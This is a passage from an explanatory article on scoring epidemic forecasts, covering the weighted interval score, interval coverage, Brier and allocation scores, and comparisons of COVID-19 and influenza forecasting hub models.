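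Forecasters often submit several intervals and a median, $m$. The weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher and colleagues recommend for epidemic forecasts, combines all of them. With $K$ intervals,

$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{K + \frac{1}{2}}\left(\frac{1}{2}|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\text{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The weight $\alpha_k/2$ cancels the factor $2/\alpha_k$ in the penalties, so each interval adds $\alpha_k/2$ times its width and, if it misses, the full distance from the outcome to its nearer end. With no intervals ($K = 0$), the WIS is the absolute error. An average WIS is in the same units as MAE, and lower is better. The WIS is proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

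Suppose two forecasters both give a median of 100 deaths. The confident forecaster's 50% and 95% intervals are 95–105 and 85–115, while the cautious forecaster's are 80–125 and 45–180. The table breaks down each forecaster's WIS for two possible outcomes.

| | Outcome | Absolute error | Width | Interval penalties | Median error | WIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 104 | 4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.8 | **2.1** |
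| Cautious | 104 | 4 | 5.9 | 0 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| Confident | 150 | 50 | 1.3 | 32.0 | 10.0 | 43.3 |
| Cautious | 150 | 50 | 5.9 | 10.0 | 10.0 | **25.9** |

When the outcome is 150, the confident forecaster's intervals miss by 45 and 35. These distances add up to 80, and dividing by 2.5 gives the penalty of 32. The cautious forecaster's 95% interval contains the outcome, and their 50% interval misses by only 25.

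The two forecasters have the same absolute errors in both cases, so MAE and RMSE cannot distinguish them. Which forecaster has the lower average WIS depends on how often bad weeks occur. If the outcome were 150 in one week out of ten and 104 in the rest, the confident forecaster would have the lower average, at 6.2 against 8.6, despite only 90% coverage. Coverage and WIS can therefore disagree, as they did for two influenza models that Bracher and colleagues compared. One model's 80% intervals contained 88% of the outcomes, and the other's contained all of them. The second model's coverage was further from 80%, but its average WIS was lower (0.25 percentage points against 0.35).

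Low coverage can occur because the intervals are too narrow or because they are in the wrong place. An evaluator can distinguish these causes by recording what share of the forecast distribution was below each outcome. These shares cluster near both 0% and 100% if the intervals are too narrow, but only near 100% if the forecasts are too low.

For outcomes far outside every interval, the WIS grows by one death for each extra death of error, just as MAE does. Some evaluators prefer the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. It penalises forecasts that nearly ruled out the outcome much more heavily. Bracher and colleagues give an example with an outcome of 190 and two forecasts, the first with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, the second with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The second has the better WIS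 (87.8 against 103.9) because it was closer, but the first has the better logarithmic score because its wider spread made 190 slightly less improbable. For planning hospital beds, the WIS ranking seems more sensible, since the second forecast would have led to more preparation.

Scoring full distributions instead of point forecasts doesn't end the disagreements between metrics. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that different proper scores rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data.

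### Overconfidence in the US COVID-19 forecasts

Cramer and colleagues used WIS, MAE and coverage to evaluate 28 models that forecast weekly COVID-19 deaths for the US Forecast Hub. The evaluation spanned 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, and 55 locations. The table lists seven of the models, with results averaged over the 50 states and horizons of 1 to 4 weeks. The relative scores adjust for missing forecasts and are scaled so that the Hub's baseline scores 1. The baseline is a persistence forecast with intervals based on past weekly changes.

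| | Relative MAE | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | **0.66** | **0.61** | 90% | 53% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.67 | 0.63 | **93%** | 56% |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 0.78 | 0.83 | 91% | 70% |
| Covid19Sim | 0.85 | 1.02 | 34% | 11% |
| RobertWalraven-ESG | 0.97 | 1.13 | 51% | 28% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | **51%** |
| JHU_IDD-CovidSP | 1.04 | 0.99 | 82% | 33% |

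Covid19Sim's point forecasts had 15% less error than the persistence baseline, but its WIS was 2% higher. Its 95% intervals contained only 34% of the outcomes, and the penalties for the misses outweighed the benefit of better medians. If a paper had reported only MAE, Covid19Sim would have looked clearly better than the baseline. DeepGLEAM probably lost ground on WIS because its intervals were too wide, with 70% of the outcomes falling inside its 50% intervals.

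Eighteen models beat the persistence baseline on MAE, 18 beat it on WIS, and 16 beat it on both, so the two measures agree for most models on whether the forecasts are better than the baseline. Poor coverage was a much more widespread problem. Only three of the 28 models had 95% intervals that contained at least 90% of the outcomes.

The ensemble had the best relative WIS and relative MAE. It was the best model for an individual forecast less often than any other, but it was the only one to rank in the top half more than 75% of the time. UMass-MechBayes was nearly as good, but the evaluation ended before the Omicron wave, when the model's errors became several times larger than the ensemble's (see the previous section).

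Influenza forecasts have the same problem. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024) reports that MOBS-GLEAM_FLUH had an MAE of 22.3 admissions in the first season, against 24.1 for the baseline, but a relative WIS of 1.02. Its 95% intervals covered 63% of the outcomes. The model submitted 91% of the possible forecasts, so the two MAEs were calculated on slightly different sets of forecasts. In the second season it had the best relative WIS, 0.61, and its 95% intervals covered 78% of the outcomes.

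Average coverage can also hide when the misses happen. One week ahead, the FluSight ensemble's 95% intervals covered 86% of outcomes over the 2022–23 season, but only 29% in the worst week, when admissions were rising fast. Four weeks ahead, weekly coverage fell as low as 15%. A planner who relied on the season's average would have been misled in the weeks when the forecast mattered most, so evaluators should also plot coverage by week.

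The CDC stopped posting COVID-19 case forecasts in December 2021 because their prediction intervals repeatedly had low coverage during surges. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases and found that coverage of the 95% intervals fell below 50% during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves.

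### Peaks, onsets and totals

Hospitals and health agencies often want to know when a wave will start and peak, how high the peak will be and how many people will fall ill in total. Weekly errors don't measure any of these directly. Suppose the observed wave is again 100, 200, 400, 200 and 100 cases, and an agency declares the onset in the first week above 250 cases.

| | Weekly forecasts | MAE | RMSE | Correlation | Peak error | Onset | Total error |
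|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast U | 100, 200, 300, 200, 100 | 20 | 44.7 | **0.98** | -100 | **Week 3 (correct)** | -100 |
| Forecast V | 100, 300, 400, 200, 100 | 20 | 44.7 | 0.94 | **0** | Week 2 (early) | +100 |

U and V have the same MAE and RMSE because each is wrong by 100 cases in one week. U has the higher correlation and the right onset, but V has the right peak height. The choice between them depends on whether the agency needs the onset or the peak height.

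To test whether a model anticipated the peak, the evaluator has to take the highest week from a single run, not from a series of one-week-ahead forecasts, because the last runs before the peak already include most of the rise. If the model produces many simulations, the evaluator should find the peak in each one separately to avoid the flattening described earlier. For new diseases without a regular season, Bracher and colleagues suggest forecasting the highest weekly count within a moving window of weeks.

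CDC has evaluated forecasts of features of a whole season. For an earlier influenza season, its *Forecast Evaluation* averaged logarithmic scores over seasonal targets and the next four weeks. Its *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compares the combined peak with the range CDC had published in August 2025. The peak fell within that range, but the individual diseases did not follow the course experts had expected.

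Tabataba, Chakraborty and colleagues (2017), in *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts*, tested whether the choice of error measure matters for these features too. They ran one epidemic model, which moves people from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered, in six configurations ("methods"). They used each method to forecast the rest of the 2013–14 influenza season in ten US regions, with a new forecast every week. They scored eight features with six error measures. The features included the height and week of the peak, the start of the season and the time of the first sharp rise ("take-off"). The table gives three of the measures for peak height in Region 1, with ranks in brackets. Each score summarises one method's errors over successive forecast dates.

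| | MAE | RMSE | Median percentage error | Average rank on all six measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 4,992 (6) | 9,839 (6) | 170% (5) | 5.83 |
| Method 2 | 4,825 (5) | 9,770 (5) | 140% (2) | 4.17 |
| Method 3 | 3,263 (2) | 5,147 (3) | 150% (3=) | 3.00 |
| Method 4 | **2,991** (1) | **4,651** (1) | **110%** (1) | **1.17** |
| Method 5 | 3,523 (4) | 5,335 (4) | 210% (6) | 4.17 |
| Method 6 | 3,311 (3) | 4,949 (2) | 150% (3=) | 2.17 |

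Methods 3 and 6 swap second and third place between MAE and RMSE. Method 2 ranks fifth on both but second by median percentage error, probably because it made very large errors on a few forecast dates, which have little effect on the median.

The ranking changed even more between features. Method 4 was best on five of the eight but fifth of six on take-off time. The ranking also changed with the date of the forecast. Methods 4 and 6 were best at predicting the peak week for the first eight weeks, and Method 1, the worst at predicting peak height, was best for the next seven.

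### Consensus ranking

Tabataba and colleagues deal with these conflicts by averaging the ranks, which they call consensus ranking. They average first over error measures, then over features, then over regions. After the second step, Method 4 is first in Region 1 with an average rank of 2.23, and Method 5 is fourth with 3.56. Over all ten regions, Method 5 is first with 2.58, but Methods 4, 3 and 6 follow at 2.62, 2.64 and 2.72. Tabataba and colleagues reasonably treat these four as equal and drop only Methods 1 and 2.

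Hodson warns that combined scores of this kind are "not inherently meaningful", at least in terms of likelihood. He accepts a combination when its components are on the same scale and contain no duplicate information.

The consensus for peak height fails the second condition. One of its six measures, the mean absolute percentage error, is the MAE divided by a constant, because a single region and season has only one observed peak. The two measures therefore rank the methods identically, and MAE is in effect counted twice among the six. Ranks also depend on which other methods are included. Suppose X beats Y on MAE and Y beats X on RMSE, so they tie with an average rank of 1.5. If a third method is added that is last on MAE but falls between them on RMSE, X's average rank drops to 2 and Y wins, although neither forecast has changed.

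Ranks also don't show the size of the errors, as Tabataba and colleagues acknowledge. Method 4 had the best average rank for peak height, 1.17, but its forecasts were wrong by nearly three times the actual peak on average. That peak was about 1,030 cases, calculated by dividing the published MAEs by the matching percentage errors. None of the six methods was accurate enough for an agency to plan hospital beds.

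Consensus ranking is still useful for eliminating methods that do badly on almost everything, and Tabataba and colleagues end up using it this way. For choosing among the remaining methods, it is safer to follow Hodson's advice to use one main score that suits the purpose and report others for specific tasks. An agency that needs the peak height should choose the method that predicts peak height best, regardless of its average rank.

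### Direction and turning points

In the waves that Cramer and colleagues examined closely, the Hub's models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Lopez and colleagues found the same for cases. MAE and RMSE can't show this pattern, and the average bias can miss it too. The one-week-late forecast from an earlier section (100, 100, 200, 400 and 200 cases) has an average bias of zero over the five-week wave. It is 100 cases too low on average over the three weeks up to and including the peak, and 150 too high over the next two. Reporting the bias separately for rising and falling weeks would show the delay.

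Lopez and colleagues also labelled forecasts by predicted direction. A forecast was "increasing" if its whole 50% interval was above the latest observed count, which implies at least a 75% chance of a rise, and "decreasing" if the whole interval was below it. All other forecasts were "stable or uncertain", the most common label. They compared these labels with the actual phase of the epidemic, which they estimated from the reproduction number (the average number of people each case infects). "Increasing" forecasts were most common at the peak rather than during the rise, so many models predicted growth only when it was about to stop.

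A good WIS during a rise doesn't mean that a model predicted the rise. The baseline always predicts no change, but it scored better than most teams in the rising and falling phases. Lopez and colleagues attribute this entirely to the baseline's wider intervals.

Agencies most want to anticipate turning points, but if only those weeks were scored, false alarms would not be penalized, as Cramer and colleagues objected in the passage mentioned earlier. Suppose 10 weeks out of 100 are turning points. A forecaster who predicts a turn every week catches all 10. A more careful forecaster who predicts a turn in 12 weeks and is right in 6 of them catches only 60% of the turns, and so would score worse.

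The remedy is to ask for a probability of a turn every week and score all 100. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a turn happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better.

| | Turning points caught | False alarms | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of a turn | **10 of 10** | 90 | 0.90 |
| Always says 10% | None | **0** | 0.09 |
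| Says 50% in the 12 alarm weeks, 5% otherwise | 6 of 10 | 6 | **0.07** |

The careful forecaster now comes first, but only slightly ahead of one who states the long-run average every week. Because there are so few turning points, even real skill makes only a small difference to the score, and an evaluator would need data from many waves to confirm that skill. Evaluators also have to define a turning point before they see the data, because otherwise they could choose a definition that favours one model.

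### Scores based on decisions

An evaluator who knows what it costs to forecast too high or too low can build those costs into the score. Suppose a hospital pays $C$ for each bed it staffs and loses $L$ for each patient who has no bed. One more bed costs $C$ for certain and saves $L$ if demand turns out to exceed the current number. The hospital should therefore keep adding beds until the chance of running short has fallen to $C/L$. The right number of beds is the forecast quantile at level

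$$\tau = 1 - \frac{C}{L}$$

If a missing bed costs twice as much as a staffed one, $\tau$ is 0.5 and the hospital needs the median, which is the forecast that minimizes expected MAE. If a missing bed costs ten times as much, the hospital needs the 90th percentile. For the earlier lognormal belief, the 90th percentile is 279, far above both point forecasts, the median of 100 and the mean of 138.

*Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to an agency that must divide a fixed supply among several places. Computing the score takes three steps.

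1. Use the forecast to divide the $K$ available units so that the expected unmet need is as low as possible. The best division gives every place the same forecast probability of having enough. Otherwise, moving a unit to the place most likely to run short would help.
2. When the actual needs are known, add up the unmet need in all the places.
3. Subtract the unmet need that would have remained even with perfect foresight, because the supply was too small.

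If place $i$ receives $x_i$ units and needs $y_i$, the allocation score is

$$\sum_i \max(0,\, y_i - x_i) - \max\left(0,\, \sum_i y_i - K\right)$$

In their example, the forecasts of need in two places are exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4. Based on these forecasts, the best way to divide 10 units is 2 and 8. The actual needs are 1 and 10, so the second place is 2 units short. Total need is 11, so a shortage of 1 was unavoidable, and the score is 2 - 1 = 1. Doubling both forecasts would leave the division and the score unchanged. The forecasts in this example affect the allocation score only through the relative need they predict, much as correlation depends only on the shape of a series.

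Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions two weeks ahead during the first Omicron wave. They imagined an agency sharing 15,000 units among the states and Washington DC, with one unit needed per admission. On 3 January 2022, near the peak, the scores for three of the ten models were:

| | Allocation score | Average WIS |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select | **669** | 133 |
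| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | **91** |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |

JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of the ten models but the third-worst allocation score. Allocating resources by its forecasts would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were too low, which worsened its WIS, but they better predicted which states would need the most.

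Over 13 weeks the two scores agreed more closely, with the same four models at the top but in a different order. Dividing the supply by population, which requires no forecast, gave an average allocation score of 464. The Hub ensemble did better, at 389, but no individual model did. A low WIS therefore doesn't guarantee that using a forecast will allocate supplies better than dividing them by population.

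The result depends on the hypothetical decision. Allocation scores were highest when total need was close to the supply, because how the supply is divided matters little when there is plenty for everyone or almost nothing to share. The score also leaves out fairness between states and any effect of the forecast on the epidemic. Gerding and colleagues had to reconstruct full distributions from the 23 quantiles that teams submitted, and the teams didn't know they would be scored this way. To use the score properly, a hub could announce it in advance and ask each team for its proposed allocation.

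### What the forecast hubs score now

The WIS is now the main score at the large forecasting hubs. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, from June 2026, scores hospital admission forecasts with a relative WIS on log-transformed counts, and forecasts of influenza-like illness from earlier seasons with the logarithmic score. The FluSight evaluation of 2021–23 lists WIS, MAE and coverage in its main table, but neither RMSE nor correlation. In Europe, *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) uses the WIS to score forecasts one to four weeks ahead for 26 countries. In *Metro-level Forecasts of Influenza During the 2025-2026 Season*, Flu MetroCast Hub promised WIS results in real time and an end-of-season evaluation with a pre-registered plan, which prevents evaluators from choosing a score after seeing which forecasts did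 best.

MAE is still common alongside the WIS, and the two can rank different models first. The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, compares influenza models. PSI-PROF had the best average WIS (128.6, against 140.8 for the ensemble), while CEPH-Rtrend_fluH had the best MAE (187.4 against 196.6). Most models' 95% intervals were too narrow. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (2026) describes WIS and MAE as the more standard measures in the field, but uses the Brier score and two other measures because traders in these markets bet on ranges of outcomes.

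CDC publishes its forecasts with prediction intervals. Its *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) covered hospital admissions and the percentage of emergency department visits in October 2026. According to CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026), the influenza ensemble has been among the most accurate forecasts in past seasons but may not reliably predict rapid changes, and its accuracy had declined again during such changes that winter.

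Hubs mostly rank each model by its own accuracy, although their main product is an ensemble. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) argues that hubs should also publish how much each model improves the ensemble. Suppose one model has unbiased errors and an RMSE of 10. Averaging it with a near-copy leaves the RMSE at about 10. Averaging it with a model that has an RMSE of 14, but unbiased errors that are independent of the first model's, lowers the RMSE to about 8.6. A ranking by RMSE, MAE or WIS would still put the near-copy ahead of the model that improves the ensemble.
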